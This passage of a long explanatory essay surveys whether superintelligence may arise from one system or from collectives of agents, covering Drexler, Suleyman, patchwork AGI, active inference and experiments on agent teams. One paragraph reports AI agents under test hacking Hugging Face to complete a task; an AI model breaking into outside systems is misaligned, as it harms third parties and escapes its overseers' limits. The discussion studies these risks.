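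Belova and colleagues expect their approach to use orders of magnitude less energy per query, because only the relevant small models need to run. The saving depends on which large model they are compared with. The computation needed for each word depends mainly on how many of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) are active. A specialist with 8 billion parameters uses 125 times fewer than a trillion-parameter model that activates all of them. But many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some parameters for each word. If the trillion-parameter model activates 40 billion, a general model and four specialists, each with 8 billion parameters, use just as many in total, assuming all five process the same amount of text.

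Even if small models save no energy, they have an advantage because they can run on a phone. A rural clinic could get expert advice without an internet connection or the permission of a company that owns a data centre.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed a commercial version of the specialised approach in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). His systems would be "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy. He expects them to be easier to align and control than a superintelligence built to outperform people at everything.

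Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, which coordinates the diagnosis of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He reports that it solved 85 per cent of them, while human doctors solved about 20 per cent at best. The result is impressive, but Microsoft made the comparison itself, and the published cases are not typical of ordinary patients.

Suleyman also promises everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and feel supported, which is hard to call domain-specific. It sounds rather like the assistant that the AI chief at rival Meta wants, which would know each user's goals, habits and blind spots, according to The News International's *AI superintelligence race*. In Microsoft's plan, then, limits on autonomy seem to matter more than limits on subject matter. Suleyman says AI shouldn't set its own goals, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief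 Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’*. In a September 2026 essay on Microsoft's code of conduct for its models, he wrote that the company would "happily trade some autonomy for control", as Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed* reports.

The trade-off works only if Microsoft can stay competitive while making it. Suleyman admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, and he says companies and governments will have to coordinate to prevent this. Microsoft is also new to the field. When Suleyman announced his superintelligence team, Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's earlier agreement with OpenAI had barred the company from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train.

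### Drexler's expectations in late 2026

Drexler was largely right that AI would help to improve AI through a development process. Claude models now write most of Anthropic's code, but people still set the priorities and decide when to release a new model, and no model has had to rewrite itself. He was also right that the same technology could provide a wide range of services, including translation, programming and medical advice.

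Drexler was wrong to expect mostly separate, specialised systems, since one general-purpose model can now provide many of these services. He was even more mistaken in claiming that general agents would offer "no compelling value". Companies now run many agents on long assignments because they find it useful to leave the intermediate decisions to software. Drexler has since said that general agents may be easier to build than he thought, and that people will probably build them.

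The idea that bounded tasks keep AI systems within bounds also looks weaker. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Suleyman, quoted in CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*, saw "remarkably sophisticated behaviors emerging across swarms of powerful AIs" in the attack. A test is a bounded task, but that doesn't limit the methods an agent may use to complete it. Drexler argued that strong optimisation for a task keeps a system focused on that task. This holds only if training penalises harmful side effects. If training rewards only the result, it can reward an agent for breaking into another company's computers.

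CAIS was partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and the recommendation has held up better. A company can still give each agent a deadline, a budget and access to only the files it needs, and use a different model to check the work. These limits take time and money, so a company that expects its rivals to ignore them will be tempted to ignore them too.

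## Intelligence as a property of groups

Drexler's services have general ability only as a collection, but people assemble the collection and decide what to ask of it. Three researchers at Google make a broader claim about intelligence itself. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that intelligence has always grown through groups and will do so again. They think the popular picture of one machine raising itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong". Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

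1. Earlier jumps in intelligence came from new social units, not from better individual brains.
2. Reasoning is social, even inside a single AI model.
3. AI continues the sequence, because language models learn from what people have said and written to one another.
4. The next jump will therefore come from a society of people and AIs, not from a single mind.

### Transitions and the cultural ratchet

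The first premise is based on an idea from biology. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called certain rare events in evolution "major transitions". In many of them, separate living things combined into a new kind of individual. Free-living bacteria became mitochondria, which supply energy inside larger cells. Single cells formed animals, and solitary insects formed colonies. After such a transition, most of the parts can reproduce only as members of the whole.

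Evans and colleagues, in an essay in *Science*, see a similar pattern in the history of thinking. They say that intelligence in primates increased with the size of the social group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Human language then created what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet, in which each generation keeps what earlier ones learned and adds to it. A boatbuilder can improve the rudder without reinventing the hull. Writing, law and bureaucracy later stored knowledge and procedures outside anybody's head. In one of their examples, a Sumerian scribe kept accounts for a grain system without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

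The ratchet is the best evidence for the premise. Human brains have barely changed in the last ten thousand years, while what people can do together has grown enormously. The evidence from primates is much less helpful. If life in large groups favoured cleverer primates, the result was bigger individual brains, and the premise gives little weight to improvements of that kind. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and without that growth there might have been no language for the ratchet to build on.

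The grain system may have been more intelligent than the scribe and still have served the temple better than it served him.

The third premise fits language models well, since they learn mostly from human writing. It fits less well where a system learns from its own experience. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian news report on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, gives the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play this way. If later systems learn mainly from their own experiments and proofs, human culture may matter to them only as a starting point.

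### Why machines may not repeat the history

People formed groups partly because they had few other ways to become more capable. Nobody could enlarge an adult's brain or copy one engineer's memory into another. An AI company can build a larger model and copy it as often as its computers allow. Suppose a problem requires expertise in ten fields, and a person needs five years to learn each. One person would need fifty years, so people form a team of ten specialists. A large model may learn all ten in one training run and not need a team.

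The history therefore shows that groups can achieve more than their members when the members are hard to improve, but not that a group will outperform a single system whose designers can improve it directly. This objection doesn't prove that the single system will do better, though. Even a very capable system would probably divide its work, because signals take time to cross a data centre and separate lines of research can proceed at the same time.

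Major evolutionary transitions also tend to end in unity, which is a problem for an argument about plurality. *On What is Intelligence?*, a review of Agüera y Arcas's book on the subject, describes the aftermath of evolution's mergers as "efficiencies gained, liberties lost, powers centralized". The cells of a human body descend from organisms that lived independently, but they now serve one body, which kills cells it doesn't need. If people and AIs went through such a transition, people could become parts of one new individual. Evans and colleagues instead compare the future to a city, whose residents keep their own lives and can move away. That would be far better for people, but evolution has produced bodies as well as societies, and the analogy with evolution gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

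The second premise may support integration just as well. Evans and colleagues report that some AI models rewarded only for correct answers began to reason in something like a conversation between several viewpoints, which the paper calls a "society of thought". The viewpoints share one network and one owner, and together produce one answer. Evans and colleagues also imagine an agent that creates an internal society to discuss a hard problem. A member that gets stuck creates a smaller society of its own, and each society dissolves once it has an answer. A single company could own the agent and all its societies.

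The sides in an internal debate also have nothing to lose. A lawyer can rehearse both sides of a case in her head, but she probably won't look for her own mistakes as hard as an opponent paid to find them would.

These objections come from examining the essay's own steps. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam objects to a related idea. He argues that running more agents in parallel mostly adds speed, while the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. For example, if 100 agents work independently and each has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. But if the problem needs a concept that none of the agents can form, even a million of them have no chance of solving it.

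Naam concedes that there is little data and that the returns may change. Noah Smith, who published the piece on his blog, isn't sure how much the limit matters while the underlying models keep improving. The objection is also stronger against a crowd of identical copies than against the mixed society that Evans and colleagues recommend, with specialists, hierarchy and organised disagreement. But such a society has drawbacks too. The number of possible pairs grows from 45 among ten agents to 499,500 among a thousand. *Что будет после AGI* mentions that coordination losses grow with the number of agents and that errors can spread among them.

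### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes, on economic grounds, the patchwork AGI hypothesis, according to which general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general alone. The most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so companies often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Agents with different skills and tools can then pass work to one another through shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, rather than a property of any single machine.

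The main example is a financial report. Agent A takes the request and has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures, and A combines everything into a summary. Together, the four agents can analyse a company's finances, which none of them can do alone.

However, these agents differ largely in what they can access. One general-purpose model could do all four jobs if its owner gave it a search engine, a document reader and somewhere to run code. Single models have also improved. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had a time horizon of under three hours on software tasks, meaning that the models completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. In 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. As single models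 become more capable, fewer jobs will need a patchwork of agents to supply missing skills, but cost and permission will still be reasons to use one. For example, a bank may refuse to let an outside agent read its accounts but allow its own agent to answer the outside agent's questions.

A network could become general gradually, as its members gain skills, or suddenly, if somebody introduced a better orchestrator, the software that decides which agent does what. It might not need an orchestrator, because agents could find and hire one another. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network that included people patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and gave people only narrow or physical tasks. An engineer could then have interesting, well-paid work even though no person had chosen the system's goals.

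Nobody might notice the moment when such a network became general. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs:

- The network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general.
- The best groups of agents manage increasingly complex tasks, and new collaborations keep producing new kinds of ability.
- Some agents settle into a stable, closely connected cluster, which they call an "intelligence core".
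- Problem-solving ability jumps while the agents gather resources and coordinate more closely.

The first sign requires some care. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the best agent solves 55, and 80 can each be solved by at least one agent. A network that sends each task to the right agent will score 80 without doing anything its members can't do alone. If it scores 92, the extra 12 come from working together. This would be hard to measure in a real economy, because companies keep their records private and agents can copy themselves, disappear or act through other agents. Tomašev and colleagues also allow that general ability may grow continuously, in which case any date for its arrival would be somewhat arbitrary.

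### Agents that share a model of the world

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues at the AI company VERSES want to derive collective intelligence from a general theory of how living things persist. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, start from active inference. In this theory, an agent has beliefs about how hidden causes produce what it senses, and it perceives, learns and acts so as to make its observations as predictable as possible. Formally, it minimises a quantity called variational free energy:

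free energy = complexity − accuracy

Complexity measures how far the agent's new beliefs have moved from its old ones. Accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that the new beliefs give to what the agent observed. Its maximum is zero.

Friston and colleagues imagine a person in a dark room with a large animal. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be an elephant or a horse, and then she feels a thick leg. An elephant would give her that sensation 80 per cent of the time and a horse 20 per cent. The table shows three ways she could respond, measured in bits.

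| New belief that it is an elephant | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.32 | 1.32 |
| 80% | 0.28 | −0.72 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −0.32 | 1.32 |

She ignores the evidence if she stays at 50 per cent and overreacts to it if she becomes certain. The best belief is 80 per cent, which is also the answer ordinary probability theory gives.

Suppose five friends join her in the room, and each of the six touches a different part of the animal and tells the others what it feels like. If all six reports are independent and each favours an elephant by 4 to 1, together they favour it by 4^6, or 4,096, to 1. To combine their reports, the friends need common concepts, such as "trunk" and "tail", and words for them. This is what Friston and colleagues mean by sharing part of a world model. Each friend has separate beliefs about where she is standing, but they all share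 an account of what is in the room. Friston and colleagues expect shared goals to emerge from such shared models.

However, one person who touched the same six places in turn would also reach odds of 4,096 to 1, only more slowly. The mathematics explains how a group can pool evidence, but it doesn't show that the group will know more than a single mind that could gather the same evidence as quickly. The pooling also fails if the reports aren't independent. If five friends repeat what the first one said, the odds are still 4 to 1, and anyone who counts six separate reports will be far too confident, a mistake that copies of one AI model could easily make.

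Friston and colleagues derive the formula for free energy and the rule for updating beliefs. They also claim that everything that exists can be described as making inferences, even a rock, whose interior in a sense "knows" that its surroundings are below its melting point. A description that fits rocks can't by itself predict that AIs will form a superintelligence, so that forecast is a hope about engineering. In a table of their progress, they rate the theory of shared intelligence as "established" but both working software and large-scale use as "aspirational", with a timeframe of eight years. They leave open whether a new collective mind would emerge.

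A small simulation casts some doubt on the idea that mutual understanding leads to shared goals. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, placed two agents on a ring of 60 cells. One sensed food well and the other badly. Each had a private target, and they also had one target in common. In 180 runs, Kaufmann and colleagues let the weak agent infer its own position from its partner's movements. The weak agent then settled on a target faster, but the pair's collective performance didn't improve, because both agents still went to their private targets about half the time.

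Collective performance improved when Kaufmann and colleagues made both agents ignore their private targets, and it was best when the weak agent could also learn from its partner. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, which rewards closeness to the shared food. A setting in the program also imposed the common goal, so the agents didn't work it out themselves. The simulation therefore supports the view that groups do better with shared goals, but doesn't show where those goals would come from.

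Friston and colleagues say their network must protect people's individuality, partly because each person knows something that nobody else does. This is a decent reason to keep people involved, but it would weaken if machines came to know everything useful that people know. They give the human body as an example of harmony, though its individual cells have very little protection.

### Superintelligence that already exists

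Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks people have lived with superintelligence for thousands of years. In a talk described in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counted corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can do things that no individual can. He mentioned Japan's Kaizen system, in which factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process. No worker could learn everything about making a car, but with the right information each could improve one step. Weyl wants AI to extend relationships like these. He thinks AI systems that engineers separate from people become less useful, and also dangerous because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable.

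RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* makes a similar claim about machines. It describes the millions of AI models and agents already in use as a distributed superintelligence, because together they can do what no single model can.

Both claims set a low bar for superintelligence. By the standard of Genewein and colleagues, a corporation isn't superintelligent merely because it is large. If the word covers car companies and churches, people will need another one for a machine that could outperform them all. But Weyl's comparison is still useful, because people already have long experience of very capable collectives that don't serve them well. A tobacco company, for example, can make and sell cigarettes far better than any of its employees could alone, and its customers are worse off for it.

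### When many become one

The plural accounts leave open the difficult question of when a group of agents amounts to a single agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit approach it through a puzzle called the discursive dilemma.

Suppose three judges must decide whether a shipping company owes a hospital damages for spoiled vaccines. Under the law, the company owes damages only if the contract required refrigeration and the company failed to provide it.

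| | Did the contract require refrigeration? | Did the company fail to refrigerate? | Does it owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. If the court votes on the damages, the company wins, although most of the judges accept each of the two points that would make it pay. If the court votes on the two points and applies the law to the results, the company must pay, although two of the three judges think it shouldn't. If every judge is equally likely to accept or reject each point, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9 per cent, produce this conflict.

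List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always avoid such conflicts if it allows members to hold any consistent set of opinions, treats all members alike and treats all questions alike. To be consistent, a group must sometimes reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. In that sense it is a group agent, with judgements of its own. Tomašev and colleagues rely on this work when they say that a collective of AIs may have motives its members lack.

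*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group counts as one agent if treating it as a single agent rationally pursuing some goal successfully predicts its behaviour, including how it responds when circumstances change. This test doesn't depend on how the group's members reason.

They apply the test to a common AI design called actor-critic. One part, the critic, aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The other part, the actor, chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part aims at the reward itself. But if an engineer changes which actions bring reward, the critic revises its predictions and the actor changes its behaviour to match. Together they act like one agent whose goal is the reward. A group can therefore have a goal that none of its members has.

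Jørgensen and colleagues also prove, roughly and under some technical assumptions, that the whole can't be an agent in any interesting sense if every part follows a fixed policy whatever the rest of the system does. A hundred vending machines with fixed programs meet this condition. AI agents that learn from one another and adjust their plans generally don't, so the proof doesn't rule out a group agent emerging from them.

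Jørgensen and colleagues then show how much can depend on a group's rules. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much pollution their own country should produce. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home but dislike total world pollution. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with one goal. They compared the errors in these predictions with those of a forecast that pollution would stay the same.

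| Voting rule | How it works | Change in error from treating countries as agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Charges citizens for the effect of their votes on others, so that honesty pays | 95.0% lower |
| Median | Picks the middle of the levels that citizens vote for | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | Lets one citizen, drawn at random, decide | 9.3% higher |

A country of quarrelling citizens behaves much like one agent under the first two rules, but not under the third. This is a proof of concept with invented citizens, and the researchers made prediction easier by giving countries the same kind of goal as their citizens. But it illustrates why the number of members in a group is a poor guide to how many agents it behaves like.

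AI agents could merge in this sense more easily than people do. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the members of a collective may be copies of one model, which reduces conflict between them, and that a coordinating agent could in principle deal with each one directly. A million copies might not need the layers of managers that a human organisation of that size needs. Those managers may misunderstand an order or refuse to pass it on.

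## What experiments show about one system against many

A million copies of one model may be easy to direct, but they may also make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose five doctors each judge whether a patient has a rare infection, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time, because it is wrong only when at least three doctors err on the same patient. If four of them copy the fifth, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time. If they copy her in half the cases and judge independently in the other half, it is right 87 per cent of the time.

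Adding doctors would help little in the last example. Even a million of them couldn't be right more than 90 per cent of the time, because half the cases would still depend on one person's judgement. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If five independent doctors each recognise an unusual disease only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right just 32 per cent of the time.

The calculation also applies to five answers from one model. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question can differ. Asking it five times and taking the most common answer is called self-consistency. The five answers share the model's consistent errors but not all of its random ones. An experiment that compares a team of AI agents with one agent answering once therefore can't separate the benefit of more attempts from the benefit of the agents talking to one another.

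### Diversity and ability

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". In the theorem, each problem solver has a fixed way of improving a solution and eventually gets stuck. The solvers work in turn, each starting where the last one stopped.

Suppose four painkillers, A, B, C and D, relieve pain by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Chemist X can turn A or B into C but can't improve C. Chemist Y can turn A into B and C into D but can't improve B. If they are equally likely to start from any of the four drugs, X alone reaches 3.25 points on average and Y alone reaches 3. Two chemists with X's skills still average 3.25. X and Y together always reach D, because each can continue where the other gets stuck.

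The theorem's main assumptions are that no solver ever makes a solution worse, no solver always finds the best solution, someone in the pool can improve any solution short of the best, and one type of solver does best on average. If these hold and the pool is large enough, a random group will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best individual performers. The best performers in a huge pool are all the same type, so they get stuck on the same solutions, while a large enough random group includes someone who can improve any solution where others get stuck.

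The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions, since it assumes that someone can always make progress and concludes that a group with enough different people will. She also pointed out that the original version needed the further assumption that no two solutions are equally good.

Her objection seems mathematically right, though the example still describes something that happens in real laboratories. For the choice between one system and many, the more important assumption is that no single solver always finds the best solution. A chemist who knew both X's methods and Y's would reach D every time without help. A superintelligence might be in that position on many problems, or might learn Y's methods by watching Y. The theorem is therefore a reason to want several methods, whether they belong to one mind or to several.

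### Collective intelligence in human groups

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* that groups of people have something like a general intelligence. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and a single factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in their scores. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members and to the intelligence of its most intelligent member. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and when no one dominated the conversation.

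Other researchers have since disputed the result. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed data from this and later studies and found little support for a single factor. They suggested that a few groups that did badly at everything because they made no effort could produce much the same pattern. In the same year Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran new studies in which members' own IQ accounted for most of the differences between groups. In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 participants and again found a general factor. In their analysis, how well members worked together predicted the factor better than their individual skill did.

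The way a group works probably matters, though the size of the effect is uncertain. But these studies compare groups only with one another, and the choice an AI company faces is closer to one between a group of five and one person who has five times as long to work.

### Teams of agents against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team. Agents in independent teams worked separately, and a program pasted their answers together. Agents in decentralised teams debated with each other. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

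| Task | Success of one agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Working at a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning how to craft objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

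In finance, using a team with a coordinator instead of a single agent raised success from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. Planning in Minecraft doesn't divide up like this. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and finished in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary. This fits Simon's point about near-decomposability, since teams gained where the parts of a task depended little on one another. Averaged across all the experiments, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents.

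Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once one agent succeeds at about 45 per cent of the tasks, because there is less left to gain and coordination still takes effort. If so, stronger models would need teams only for harder work. But the threshold is a rough guide at best. Debating teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, where one agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and coordinated teams did much worse on command-line tasks, where one agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. The estimate also comes from just six sets of tasks, and when the researchers allowed for this in their statistics, the effect behind the threshold was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

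The independent teams had the lowest average success, 37 per cent against 46.6 per cent for single agents. This is weak evidence about voting, because the program that pasted their answers together didn't compare them or count votes. The paper also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times with a coordinator. Those figures measure extra work caused by poor coordination rather than failed tasks. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of tasks and single agents 53 per cent.

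Teams also use more computation as they grow. A single agent needed about seven turns per task, while the researchers' formula predicts about 157 for a team of ten, because the agents have much more to discuss. When the researchers varied team size, teams of a weaker Google model did best with seven agents, and debating teams of a stronger model did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient team size for building web applications at about eight agents. At that size each agent uses the fewest tokens (words or pieces of words), but the team's total use still rises with every agent added.

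### When both sides get the same budget

Kim and colleagues tried to give teams and single agents equal computing budgets, but their figures are not quite consistent with that. Single agents and coordinated teams succeeded almost equally often, 46.6 and 46.3 per cent of the time, so with equal budgets they should also have had about the same number of successes per thousand tokens. The paper reports 67.7 for single agents and 21.5 for coordinated teams, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. Some of the improvement in finance may therefore have come from extra computation.

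Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled thinking tokens more strictly, giving a single agent and each of five kinds of team the same number. They tested four models on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the teacher of a film's composer was born. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0 per cent correctly on average, debating agents 38.0 per cent, and agents working one after another 37.6 per cent. The other teams scored lower. With only 100 tokens, debating agents scored 37.0 per cent and the single agent 29.0 per cent, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because 100 tokens leave almost no room for reasoning.

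There were exceptions at 500 tokens too. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 66 per cent of one set of questions with debate and 60 per cent alone. Tran and Kiela treat a single agent as equal to the best system whenever their ranges of statistical uncertainty overlap. This test is lenient because overlapping ranges can hide a real difference.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Messages between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the material the agents wrote them from. Similarly, a doctor who has read a patient's whole file can do anything that a colleague with a two-line summary can, since she could write the summary herself and reason from it. The argument assumes an ideal reader. A real model may overlook a sentence in the middle of a very long file, and a team that divides the file may find it. Tran and Kiela therefore expect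 teams to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of what it has read.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies of AI teams. Many compared a team with one model answering once. The team beat that single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them its advantage disappeared when the model could produce several answers and combine them. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single systems that could do this or that had a matched budget. The audit draws on both of the studies described above, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

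One of the audited experiments separates the effect of voting from that of debate especially well. Across 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of five agents' first answers was right 74.7 per cent of the time. When the same agents then read one another's answers and debated, accuracy fell to 71.5 per cent, even though the debate took more computation.

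*PACE* offers a simple model of how that can happen. Suppose that in each round of debate, an agent with a wrong answer has a 30 per cent chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10 per cent chance of switching to a wrong one. If 60 per cent of the agents start out right, 66 per cent are right after one round. If 80 per cent start out right, only 78 per cent are right afterwards, because there are more correct agents to mislead. At 75 per cent, the gains and losses balance. The model explains why debate could help a weak group and hurt a strong one, although it makes the unlikely assumption that an agent is equally easy to persuade however many others disagree with it.

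Debate also uses more tokens than it appears to, because every agent has to read what the others wrote. If answers are about as long as the original question, five agents that answer and then debate once use as many tokens as 20 separate answers. A fair test would compare the debate with a vote among 20 separate answers.

Agents can gain more from talking when they know different things. Suppose three hospitals each know only whether their own number of free beds is odd or even. One or two of them can't work out whether the total is odd, but all three together can. If every agent has the same documents, messages can't add this kind of information, though they might still prompt better thinking. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested both situations with one openly available model. With shared information, debate scored 1.5 points below a vote that used equally many tokens. When the evidence was divided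 among the agents, they failed to combine it, although together they had all they needed. Debate beat a vote that had a smaller budget, but it did worse than a version in which the agents received irrelevant messages, and worse than guessing among the four options.

A team of agents can finish sooner than a single agent using the same number of tokens, because its members can work in parallel, such as by each reading a different company's accounts. This matters in an epidemic, when an answer today may be more useful than a slightly better one tomorrow. The case for a team is therefore strongest when a job divides cleanly, when speed matters or when privacy keeps the evidence in separate places. A single agent is better suited to long chains of dependent steps and to questions where every agent would have the same information.

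### How teams go wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by a group led by Mert Cemri and Melissa Pan, studied how teams of AI agents fail. In the first version, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), human experts examined five software frameworks for AI teams on 150 tasks and found 14 types of failure, such as ignoring an assigned role, repeating finished work, losing track of earlier messages and checking results badly. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the study's dataset later grew to 1,642 records from seven frameworks. The study sorts the failures into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking.

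Single agents also forget things and ignore instructions, so a list of a team's failures doesn't show that one agent would have avoided them. The researchers' attempts to fix the teams are more informative. Clearer roles and better coordination helped too little to solve the problem. In a passage quoted by *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the researchers conclude that better models won't be enough either, because even an organisation of sophisticated individuals can fail badly if its structure is flawed. This prediction about future models is based on evidence from fairly weak ones.

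*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures among agents estimating the probabilities of events. In one, a minority of agents gave up the better view after the others criticized it. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. These are single cases, but in both, the agents lost the independence that makes voting useful.

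### What these tests leave out

All of these experiments measure success at tasks that take minutes or hours and have a known right answer. The pandemic government in the first example has no known right answer for how to trade infections against months of schooling. The tests also would not detect it if a team produced better financial reports for a year while the people who rely on those reports became poorer or stopped understanding their own finances.

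The agents in a team also all work for the same experimenter and pursue the same goal, so the experiments compare one system with several under a single decision-maker. A government that wanted to rule the world through AI could use the results to decide how many agents to run, but the results don't show whether people would be better off with several governments.

The experiments also don't test the specialists that Liao and colleagues have in mind, since most of the teams consist of copies of one general model with different instructions. The strongest models in the study of 260 combinations were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, and far more capable models have appeared since. Results such as the best team size could therefore change quickly.

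### Arguments inside one model

If copies of one model gain little by talking to one another, a single model might gain more by arguing with itself. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models with the same base.

Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in the reasoning: asking and answering questions, shifting to another viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to shift viewpoint, even after the researchers allowed for the length of its reasoning. These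 behaviours were also more common on harder problems.

The researchers also had Gemini look for separate "voices" in the reasoning, each with its own personality and expertise. It found five in one chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker. To test this method, the researchers removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates, and Gemini estimated the number of speakers fairly accurately. This shows that it can tell real speakers apart, but a reader looking for different voices in one person's notes would probably find some too.

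The researchers then changed the reasoning directly. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal feature that is active when a speaker expresses surprise, as in "Oh!". They tested its effect on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, the model's accuracy was 27.1 per cent without intervention, 54.8 per cent when the researchers strengthened the feature and 23.8 per cent when they suppressed it.

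This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, at least in this game, but weaker evidence that a conversation among viewpoints is what helps. The strengthened model also checked its results against the target nearly six more times per puzzle. A model that says "Oh!" may do better simply because it stops to check its work, as a person working alone might. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features helped far less, adding about four points more than strengthening unrelated features did.

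In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model on Countdown and rewarded only correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and its reasoning began to include self-questioning and contrasts between approaches, neither of which was rewarded. Shifts of viewpoint became less common again late in training, when the model needed fewer of them to find the answer.

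They also compared models first trained on written dialogues with models first trained on single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps of further training, the dialogue model got 38 per cent right and the single-voice model 28 per cent. The gap was larger with a different small model, at 40 against 18 per cent after 150 steps. But in the first comparison, a model that had trained on neither kind of example eventually caught up with the dialogue model. Starting with dialogues may speed up learning without always improving the final result.

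These experiments underlie the "society of thought" that Evans and colleagues describe. The disagreement comes from a single network, but the experiments don't settle whether the model contains a simulated group or is one mind imagining a group, and Kim and colleagues decline to choose.

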